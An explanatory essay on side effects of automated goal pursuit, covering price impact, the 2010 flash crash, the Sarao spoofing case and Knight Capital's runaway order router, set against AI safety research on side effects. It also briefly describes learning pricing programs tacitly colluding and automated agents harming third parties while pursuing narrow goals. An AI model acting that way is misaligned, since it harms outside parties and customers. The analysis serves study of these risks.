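# Unintended Effects of Automated Goal Pursuit: Evidence from Algorithmic Trading Incidents and Algorithmic Collusion

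## How trading algorithms work and how they can harm third parties

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides when to buy or sell a financial asset, how much to trade, and at what price, with little or no human involvement in individual trades. Such programs do much of the trading in shares, futures and currencies, and they seem to have made trading cheaper overall. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), by staff of the SEC, the US markets regulator, concluded that algorithms had improved trading in normal conditions but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

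Each program has a narrow target, such as selling a set number of contracts or earning as much profit as possible. In pursuing it, a program can harm people who have never dealt with its owner, mostly by changing the prices at which they buy and sell. Programs that set the prices of ordinary goods can cause the same kind of harm. AI safety researchers study a general version of this problem, in which an agent pursuing a goal damages things the goal does not cover. They have mostly studied it in small simulated worlds, but markets provide real cases.

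### The order book and price impact

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, according to the survey *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is an electronic list of all the offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. A trader adds an offer by placing a limit order at a chosen price and waiting for someone to accept it. A trader who wants to trade immediately places a market order, which is matched with the best offers on the other side. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them.

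Gould and colleagues give an example in which the bid is $1.50 and the ask is $1.53. Buyers are waiting to take two lots (a lot is the smallest tradable amount) at $1.50, one at $1.49 and several at $1.48. Someone then sells four lots immediately. The exchange fills two at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, so the seller gets a little over $1.49 on average. The best remaining bid is $1.48, and the spread has grown from three cents to five. The next person who needs to sell will get two cents less, even though there has been no news about the asset.

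How far the price moves depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Limit orders add liquidity, and market orders use it up. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) points out that cancellations also remove it. Traders can usually cancel waiting orders at any moment, so liquidity can disappear without any trades.

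The change in price that an order causes is its price impact. The simplest rule for it is a straight line:

price change = impact coefficient × quantity

Suppose a share trades at $40 and the coefficient is one cent per 1,000 shares. An order to sell 100,000 shares then pushes the price down by $1, to $39. If half the liquidity disappears and the coefficient doubles, the same order pushes the price down by $2.

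The straight line comes from a classic model by the economist Albert Kyle, and specialists call its slope "Kyle's lambda". It is a reasonable description of small orders. For large ones, Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, found a different shape. They had records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years, and in their data impact grows with the square root of the order's size:

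price change ÷ daily volatility ≈ c × √(quantity ÷ daily trading volume)

The constant c averaged 0.84 across stocks. An order worth 1% of a day's volume therefore moves the price by about 8% of a typical day's fluctuation, and an order four times as large moves it only twice as far. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same shape for Apple shares over 178 trading days, with a clearly better fit than a straight line. The linear rule therefore overestimates the impact of large orders on an ordinary day if its coefficient is set from small ones. It is still useful for reasoning because it expresses the role of liquidity as a single number. Both rules describe averages and are poor guides to the minutes when waiting orders vanish.

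Orders move prices for two reasons, according to *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report by a study group of central banks published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). An order uses up liquidity, and it may also reveal information, since a large seller may know something that other traders don't. Markets are supposed to adjust prices to new information, but when an order merely empties part of the order book, the price moves without any new information to justify it. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, offers evidence that the square-root pattern comes from this mechanical effect.

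### What trading programs are built to do

Once its owner has decided what to trade and how much, an execution algorithm splits the large order into small ones and sends them to the market according to a rule. In one of the BIS group's examples, a program has to sell $60 million of currency in an hour, and the simplest rule is to sell $1 million a minute. Another common rule, percentage-of-volume, keeps the program's trades at a fixed share of total market trading, so the program trades faster when the market is busier. The group estimates that execution algorithms handled 10–20% of immediate-delivery currency trading in 2020, or $200–400 billion a day.

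The BIS group describes a "trilemma" in designing these programs. Selling slowly keeps price impact low but leaves the owner exposed to price moves for longer. Selling fast does the reverse. A program that waits for good conditions may not finish. No program can do best on impact, risk and completion at once, so the user has to choose. The trilemma includes only costs to the owner, not costs to anyone else.

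Market-making programs instead aim to earn the spread between buying and selling prices by posting offers to buy and to sell at the same time. Their owners do not want to hold the asset for long, so a program that has just bought will normally try to sell soon to bring its position back towards zero. Many of these programs belong to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, at high speed, and hold only small positions for short times. Market makers supply much of the liquidity that execution algorithms use, but generally only while doing so is profitable.

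Other programs are designed to make a profit through any pattern of buying and selling. People write many of these programs' strategies by hand, but some programs learn a strategy, often through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward). Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that links states to actions, to increase the total reward over time. For a trading program, the state might be the order book and the program's current holdings, the action might be an order, and the reward might be the profit since the last step. For a shop's pricing program, the state might be last week's prices at the shop and its rival, and the action might be this week's price. The designer chooses the reward but not the strategy, which depends on what earns reward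 in the program's surroundings. Those surroundings include other firms' programs, which may also be learning.

### When a price change is a real loss

When the order in the earlier example pushed the share price from $40 to $39, anyone else selling 1,000 shares at that moment received $1,000 less than they would have a minute earlier. This is price-mediated harm, meaning harm that reaches a third party through changed prices or lost liquidity, without direct contact. But whoever buys those shares pays $1,000 less, so in money terms the harm is a transfer from one trader to another. Economists usually see no reason to prevent such transfers. If they did, they would also have to object to people buying houses, since each purchase tends to raise prices for other buyers.

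Sometimes the gains and losses do not cancel out. *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions* (Dávila and Korinek, 2016) identifies two ways this happens. In the first, the seller needs the money far more than the buyer does at that moment and could not have insured against the situation beforehand, so the seller's loss does more harm than the buyer's equal gain does good. In the second, a borrower's credit limit depends on the market price of the assets that secure the loan, so a lower price reduces the limit.

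A credit limit can turn a small price fall into a larger one. A borrower holds 10,000 of the $40 shares and owes $200,000, the most allowed under a limit of half the shares' value. When the price drops to $39, the limit drops to $195,000. Selling shares to repay the debt also reduces the collateral, so the borrower has to sell about 257 shares to get back within the limit. A thousand such borrowers must sell 257,000 shares, and under the linear rule those sales push the price down by another $2.57, more than the $1 fall that set them off. The square-root rule would give a smaller fall. The shares, or the factories and houses in other versions of the story, may also end up with people who can make less use of them.

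Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define a fire sale as a forced sale at a dislocated price. Dávila and Korinek show that fire sales are neither necessary nor sufficient for a real loss. With complete insurance, and credit limits that do not depend on prices, even a sharp fall in prices can be a pure transfer of wealth. One therefore cannot tell from a price chart how much damage a crash did without also knowing who was selling and why.

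Market power causes a different kind of loss. Suppose a product costs $6 to supply, and sellers who should be competing all charge $9. A customer who values it at $12 still buys it but pays an extra $3, which is a transfer to the sellers. A customer who values it at $8 doesn't buy it, so nobody gets the $2 of benefit that the sale would have created.

Prices can also stop carrying information. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, in *A Path Forward for the U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2022), argues that stock markets help the economy by establishing accurate prices, which steer capital towards productive uses. A few minutes of wildly inaccurate prices will have little effect on where capital goes. The concern is greater if prices remain less informative for long periods, or if investors come to expect such errors and avoid the market.

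### Three kinds of unintended harm

In AI safety, a side effect is something a system causes while pursuing its goal that the goal's specification neither required nor ruled out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward depends only on the box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but there are too many things the robot might damage to list them all.

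Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, sharpen this with a thought experiment in which a perfect optimiser of the same stated reward replaces the actual program. Harm that would still occur comes from the goal as specified, while harm that would disappear comes from a fault in the system pursuing it. They study only the harms that would remain and set aside those that come from the learning method. They had reinforcement learning in mind, but the test works just as well for a hand-written trading program, where harm from malfunction might come from a bug or a botched installation.

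The test is harder to apply to an execution algorithm, because price impact costs the owner money too. If a program sells 100,000 shares and its selling steadily pushes the price from $40 to $39, the owner receives about $39.50 a share and loses about $50,000. A perfect optimiser would try to reduce that loss, which would incidentally benefit other sellers. It would do nothing about harm that fell only on others, such as a price that stayed low after its last sale. The test is also hard to apply when a person types in the wrong quantity, because the program may correctly pursue a goal that nobody intended.

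Neither category covers harm that arises only when many systems act together. Suppose twenty programs each sell 5,000 of the $40 shares. One program alone would move the price by five cents, which hardly anyone would notice. If they all react to the same event and sell in the same minute, the price falls by a dollar. Removing any one program would still leave a 95-cent fall, so giving that program a better goal would achieve very little. The BIS group warned that many similar algorithms, each designed to keep its own impact small, can end up acting like one very large order. Automatic shut-offs, though meant as a safety device, can add to the problem. If many programs have similar ones and a price swing trips them all at once, liquidity disappears just when the market needs it.

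In tacit collusion, competitors keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. This takes at least two competitors, because a seller who raised prices alone would usually lose customers to the others. Research on side effects has offered little on such collective harms. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed the field in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They found that existing work dealt with the actions of a single agent, and they listed settings with several agents as an open problem.

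### How trading incidents entered writing on AI risk

In *Superintelligence*, one of the best-known books on AI risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) drew three lessons from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. First, simple programs can interact in complicated and unexpected ways. Second, a program will keep acting on a normally sound assumption after that assumption has stopped being true. Third, automation also helped to end the crash, because an automatic trading halt, which stops trading for a set time when prices move too far or too fast, took effect faster than any person could have acted.

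Bostrom calls his discussion of the episode a digression, since the programs were not especially intelligent and the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from that of a machine far more capable than people. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from market incidents about such machines. The narrower comparison with side effects still works for simple programs, because it requires only that their goal leave things out.

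Amodei and colleagues linked side effects to economics two years later, using an office cleaning robot as their running example. They wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for "the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities", the economists' term for harm to third parties. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. This is harder to apply to markets than to a broken vase, because nearly every price change pleases somebody. Lindner and colleagues mention a program that trades financial assets as an example of testing. Its designer runs it on historical data, and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Historical prices do not respond to the program's orders, so testing on them leaves out price impact unless the designer adds an estimate of it.

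## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost 573 points in one five-minute period, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC. The index reached its low at 2:47 p.m. New York time, 9.16% below the previous day's close. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. No economic or political news released in those minutes could explain the collapse.

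The SEC investigated the crash jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Their staffs released their findings on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted most of the summary. The staffs traced the start of the crash to a single large sale by an execution algorithm. Other researchers and the exchange have disputed parts of that account, but it remains the fullest reconstruction of the afternoon.

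### The order

The sale was in E-mini futures. An E-mini is a contract, settled in cash, worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth about $55,000. A fund that owns many shares can therefore sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the index (a hedge) without selling the shares. All E-minis trade in a single electronic order book run by CME Group, the Chicago exchange company.

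Investors were already uneasy that day because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The total value of waiting orders to buy E-minis fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by mid-afternoon.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The regulators did not name the company, but it was Waddell & Reed of Kansas, which had made similar trades for decades, according to Nautilus' *Why the Cause of the 2010 Stock Market Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015). The program followed a percentage-of-volume rule, aiming to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

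Only two other single-day sales of E-minis in the previous twelve months had been at least as large, and the same company had made one of them. For that earlier sale, its traders entered some orders by hand over the course of the day and used several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas all 75,000 sold in about twenty minutes on 6 May. The two days no doubt differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm, but it shows that the company knew a slower way to make a sale of this size.

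### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

At first, buyers absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders and some longer-term investors bought many of the early contracts, as did arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share. This passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

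By about 2:41 the high-frequency traders had built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, which they reduced by selling about 2,000 over the next few minutes. In the process they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which raised the market's total volume, and the program responded by selling faster. The regulators' staff noted that buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed those the program had already sold. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes.

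The crash was at its worst in the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Meanwhile, the orders waiting to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the program still had about 40,000 to sell.

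At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the safeguard works. Many traders leave stop orders with the exchange, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, and one sale can set off the next. The safeguard halts trading when a chain of these orders would carry the price outside a permitted range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. During the halt traders can enter, change and cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction. When the E-mini reopened, its price steadied and then began to climb. The program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

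Bostrom's third lesson from the crash, that automation helped to end it, depends on this halt having caused the recovery. The regulators and CME both thought it had. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, are less sure. They found that reports of some SPY trades began to reach the market late at about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data and returned once they knew which prices were stale. The halt and the relabelling came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

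### The second crisis, in individual shares

Prices of many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Firms that normally supply liquidity in shares had set their programs to pause trading when prices moved beyond set limits. The fall in the E-mini and SPY triggered many of these pauses at about the same time, and people then had to decide whether to switch the programs back on. The regulators' staff interviewed many of these firms and found that they had worried about faulty data, their own losses, and some catastrophe they had not yet heard of. They also worried that exchanges might later cancel some trades but not others, for example a firm's sale but not its matching purchase. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Ten years later the BIS group warned about this kind of simultaneous shut-off.

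Sell orders kept coming, many of them stop-loss orders that small investors had left with their brokers to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price. Brokers' trading partners, who usually fill such orders themselves, began sending most of them to the exchanges instead. Some orders reached the exchanges when there were no genuine buyers and traded against "stub quotes", the absurd prices, such as an offer to buy at a penny, that market makers posted when they did not want to trade but had to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. A few other trades took place at prices as high as $100,000 a share.

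Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled these trades that evening. They let less extreme trades stand, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold a share at half its value got nothing back. Over 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, but as many as 40 million did not. Much of the harm was a transfer from one side of a trade to the other. It was also price-mediated, since the losers had no connection with Waddell & Reed. By June, the SEC and the exchanges had introduced trading halts for individual shares.

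### Why volume is a poor guide to liquidity

A percentage-of-volume rule is a sensible way to sell in normal conditions. A busy market usually has plenty of buyers, so a program that sells more when others trade more should have little effect on the price. But volume measures trades that have already happened, while liquidity depends on how many people are still willing to trade, and on 6 May high volume did not mean high liquidity. When high-frequency traders passed the same contract among themselves five times, they added five contracts to volume without adding anyone who wanted to hold it.

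The rule also created a feedback loop, because the program's own sales led to more volume. The following illustration shows how strong such a loop can be. It is a simplified sum, and not a model of what actually happened. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of further trading in the next minute, as intermediaries pass it on, and that other trading in the market runs at B contracts a minute. Then

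sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × sales this minute)

If sales settle down to a steady rate, that rate is

steady sales per minute = 0.09B ÷ (1 − 0.09k)

With B at 20,000 and k at zero, the program sells 1,800 contracts a minute. If k is 5, the rate rises to about 3,270. If k is 10, it eventually reaches 18,000, ten times the rate with no feedback, though after ten minutes it would still be only about 11,700. Above a k of about 11, each contract the program sells leads it to sell more than one further contract in the next minute, so sales grow until the order runs out or something stops the market. This calculation leaves the program's own sales out of the volume it tracks. Counting them would be the same as adding one to k.

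Trading volumes give a rough estimate of k on 6 May. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME, said that about 1.6 million E-minis traded between 2 and 3 p.m. The program's 75,000 sales made up slightly less than 9% of the volume while it ran, so at least 830,000 contracts traded in those twenty minutes. That leaves at most about 19,000 a minute for the rest of the hour, close to the 20,000 in the illustration. While the program ran, the market traded about 42,000 contracts a minute, of which the program sold 3,750. If its sales had caused all of the extra volume, k would have been about 6. The true figure was probably lower, because many other investors were selling heavily at the same time. On this estimate, the feedback at most roughly doubled the program's average speed and did not grow without limit, although twenty-minute averages could hide a faster build-up in the worst moments.

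Almost any condition on price would have weakened the loop. An instruction to stop selling after a 2% fall, for example, would have paused the program before 2:45. A requirement that the sale last at least three hours would have kept the program to about 420 contracts a minute, however much others traded.

### What the high-frequency traders did

The loop depended on intermediaries continuing to trade with one another, so it matters whether they were behaving normally. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded on the day of the crash. The researchers classified accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold a lot but never held large positions. They used only the three days before the crash, so that an account's behaviour on 6 May could not affect its classification. They called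 the sixteen most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the others, nearly 200 accounts, market makers. The high-frequency traders did about a third of all trading on the earlier days.

The combined net holdings of the two groups of intermediaries did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the high-frequency traders' share never went much above 4,000. But between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought. This was more than the intermediaries would hold, and other accounts took on most of the contracts. These were probably in large part arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time. This fits an existing theory of crashes, in which prices can collapse without bad news if a burst of selling exceeds what intermediaries are prepared to hold.

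To see whether behaviour had changed, the researchers measured how each group's holdings moved with prices from second to second. During the fall, this relationship differed from the previous three days for market makers, but the researchers found no significant change for high-frequency traders. The sixteen high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as the price was dropping, whereas the market makers kept what they had bought until after the halt.

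Even on ordinary days, the sixteen high-frequency traders tended to trade just before the price moved. From 3 to 5 May they made 34% of the sales to waiting buy orders, but 55% of those in the last 100 contracts before the best bid fell. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) conclude in *‘Flash Crash’*, a shorter account of the same work, that high-frequency traders are not just an electronic version of traditional market makers.

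Trading behavior that stays unchanged can still do harm. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, since prices and holdings affect each other. A program that sells contracts whenever it holds a few thousand does little damage when there are plenty of buyers, but when there are very few, it adds to the selling and to the volume that a percentage-of-volume program tracks.

The sell program did what its instructions required, and nothing else in the sequence looks like a malfunction either. A perfect optimiser given the same instructions would have sold at the same pace, so by Lindner and colleagues' test, the program's part in the harm came from its goal as specified. Its owner presumably also wanted a decent price, but nobody had put that in the instructions. The goal alone was not enough to cause a crash, though. The fall also depended on other firms' programs, each keeping to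 its own limits on what it would hold, and the share-price crisis depended on many separate safety pauses tripping together.

### Was the order large enough to matter?

In their report, the regulators did not blame the order alone. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there had been "no one culprit" and described a market already short of buyers. CME still objected to the attention the order received.

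The day after the report came out, CME Group (2010) called the order a legitimate hedge and pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. More than half of the order went through while the price was rising.

CME had an interest in defending its own market, but the figures seem right. However, shares of total volume make the order look small because so much of that volume was intermediaries trading with each other. A better comparison is with the net selling by longer-term investors that somebody had to absorb. Up to 2:45 that came to just over 80,000 contracts, of which the program sold about 35,000, or more than 40%. Without the program, and with everything else unchanged, buying by longer-term investors would have slightly exceeded selling, though some of those buyers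 were presumably attracted by the falling price. CME also argued that by keeping to 9% of volume the seller had tried to "dynamically adapt to market liquidity", but the assumption that volume would track liquidity failed.

The point about the rising market is harder to answer. After the halt, the program sold its last 40,000 contracts at about 7,000 a minute, up from about 2,700 a minute before the halt, and the price rose. So the program's heavy selling was not enough on its own to push the price down, and did so only when buyers were scarce.

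Ordinary rules for price impact also support CME's position. The order equalled about 3% of the average daily volume on the three days before the crash. Under the square-root rule that Sato and Kanazawa found in Tokyo, an order of that size should move the price by about 15% of a typical day's fluctuation, which for this index would have been well under 1%, but the E-mini fell by more than 5%. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, which covers the 2010 crash and four others, argues instead that a given fraction of daily volume moves prices much further in a very large market than in the market for a single small share, which would make big sales a more plausible cause of crashes. Neither approach was designed for a market in which 99% of the waiting buy orders had gone.

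Nanex, a company that sells market data, objected more specifically that the program had never sold directly to waiting buyers and had only posted offers for others to accept. If so, it could hardly have emptied the buy side of the book. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two economists with access to the seller's trading records, found that half of its orders were market orders.

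CME Group (2015) later went further, saying that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' summary, which describes a liquidity crisis in E-mini futures and then a second one in shares.

### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, propose another explanation for why the fall was so severe, which is that arbitrageurs stopped trading between the futures and stock markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-minis and sell SPY or the underlying shares whenever the futures get too cheap, so a large seller of E-minis can rely on buyers in the stock market too. Without arbitrageurs, the seller has to find buyers in the futures market alone. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence for this explanation suggestive.

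Yueshen described the results for a general audience in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. At the widest point, a trader could have bought an E-mini for over 1% less than the price at which they could sell the equivalent amount of SPY. Traders would normally close such a gap almost at once, because it offers a nearly risk-free profit. Waddell & Reed's program hurt the company as well as others, because it did much of its selling while the gap was open. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value.

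The timing limits how much broken arbitrage can explain. Aldrich and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27. The E-mini had been falling steeply for about three minutes by then, so the breakdown could have contributed to the final plunge in the futures but not to the start of the fall. The breakdown fits the crisis in individual shares better, since Yueshen says that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

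Aldrich and colleagues checked whether price information had stopped passing between the markets. On a normal day, a change in the E-mini's price in Chicago leads traders to adjust their SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey 7 or 8 milliseconds later. On 6 May this response continued right up to the halt, so a lack of information did not stop the arbitrage. The response disappeared after the halt and did not return until about 2:55. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached their risk limits. As prices kept falling, they would have kept buying E-minis and selling SPY, with no chance to reverse those trades, until the firms that guaranteed their positions refused to let them take on more. If that is right, the one-way selling caused the arbitrage to fail, and the failure then made the crash worse. The failure would then be more a part of the regulators' explanation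 than an alternative to it.

### Toxic order flow

A market maker loses money by trading with people who know more than it does. If it buys from sellers who have good reason to expect the price to fall, it will be left with an asset that is about to lose value. Economists call a stream of orders "toxic" when it is likely to cause this kind of loss, and market makers who detect it have good reason to withdraw.

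David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that toxicity had been building well before the crash. Their measure, VPIN, is based on the imbalance between buying and selling within blocks of equal trading volume. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, VPIN reached abnormal levels in the hours before prices collapsed.

This would help to explain why more than half of the morning's buy orders had disappeared before Waddell & Reed started selling. It does not explain why the collapse came at 2:42 or why the market recovered so quickly. One-sided selling can also be toxic for market makers even if the sellers have no special information, and Waddell & Reed, which was hedging shares it held, presumably had none. The measure could therefore reflect the same selling pressure that the regulators described.

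VPIN uses completed trades and does not directly count the orders still waiting in the book, which may limit its value as a warning. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014), in work for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tested various warning measures on a simulated market whose traders followed very simple rules. The measures that used more detailed order-book data predicted crashes best, and also did best on a small set of real data from 6 May. One crash is a weak test, but the result makes sense given how misleading volume was that afternoon.

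### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader of E-minis, of contributing to the crash. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the complaint, Sarao's program most often placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels, from the fourth-best offer to the seventh-best. These were far enough from the current price that nobody was likely to accept them, and the program moved them as the market moved. Other traders would see 2,400 extra contracts for sale and might conclude that the price was about to fall. The economist Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the government, presented an analysis suggesting that such imbalances between sell and buy orders affected prices.

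Aldrich and colleagues tested this claim with the full E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. They found a large excess of sell orders at the deeper price levels in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if Sarao was spoofing. But similar imbalances appeared on several days in late April and early May when there was no crash.

They then measured how the imbalance at each level related to the price change over the next five seconds, using 34 days from April 2010 to August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at Sarao's usual levels was associated with a fall of 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of one percent. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the halt, about 37,000 times as much. A second method, which allowed effects to build up over two minutes, gave estimates of at most a few hundredths of a basis point. These effects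 depended heavily on including 6 May, and without that day the main estimate for Sarao's levels was no longer statistically significant.

These are average effects, so they would not reveal an unusual reaction on a single day. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may have tracked the deeper levels of the book and withdrawn because of Sarao's orders there. Nobody outside the firms concerned knows what information those programs used. Still, the regulators' 2010 explanation fits the data without Sarao. Aldrich and colleagues also built a simple simulation in which a large sale into a fragile market produces a flash crash without spoofing, though they note that other models might do the same.

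Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but Aldrich and colleagues think spoofing probably did not cause the crash. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They suggest that, with the market so fragile, any of millions of actions that day might have set off the fall.

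## Knight Capital's runaway order router, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage firm, had no working check for whether it had finished. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it bought and sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. By contrast, the program that sold E-minis on 6 May 2010 stopped once it had sold the 75,000 contracts its owner wanted to sell.

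The most detailed account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings and paid a $12 million penalty for breaking the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges.

### How the router lost its count

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time, including orders from online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from another part of Knight's systems. For each parent order, it sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on available liquidity.

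An older SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares traded as its child orders were filled, and stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code so that another application could use it. As a result, Power Peg could no longer use the count to determine when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, and the fault had no effect for seven years.

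In simplified form, Power Peg's original rule was

send another child order while shares filled < shares ordered

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 at a time. After five orders the total is 500, the condition no longer holds, and the router stops. But if the total never reaches this part of the program, "shares filled" stays at zero, so the condition always holds and the router keeps sending child orders.

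Knight wrote new router code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

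Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

The first signs of trouble were automatic emails that Knight's systems began sending at 8:01 a.m. about a separate group of orders, intended for trading before the market opened. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's systems sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived.

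When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS. When announcing the case, the SEC said the router was "unable to recognize when orders had been filled".

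The router sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second and about 100 shares a trade. Each of the 212 customer orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades, totaling 1.9 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It was short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

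Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The positions were in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to any unfilled customer order, so the firm already had, in effect, a record that the router was overshooting. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the router, and Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions were coming from.

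Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, often a sensible fix, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This brought the old code back into use while orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too.

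Knight's failure was unusual mainly in its size. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) is based on interviews with people at more than thirty trading firms, brokers, exchanges and other businesses. Every exchange in the sample, and two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money, had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. One firm had two such incidents, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

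### Who lost money

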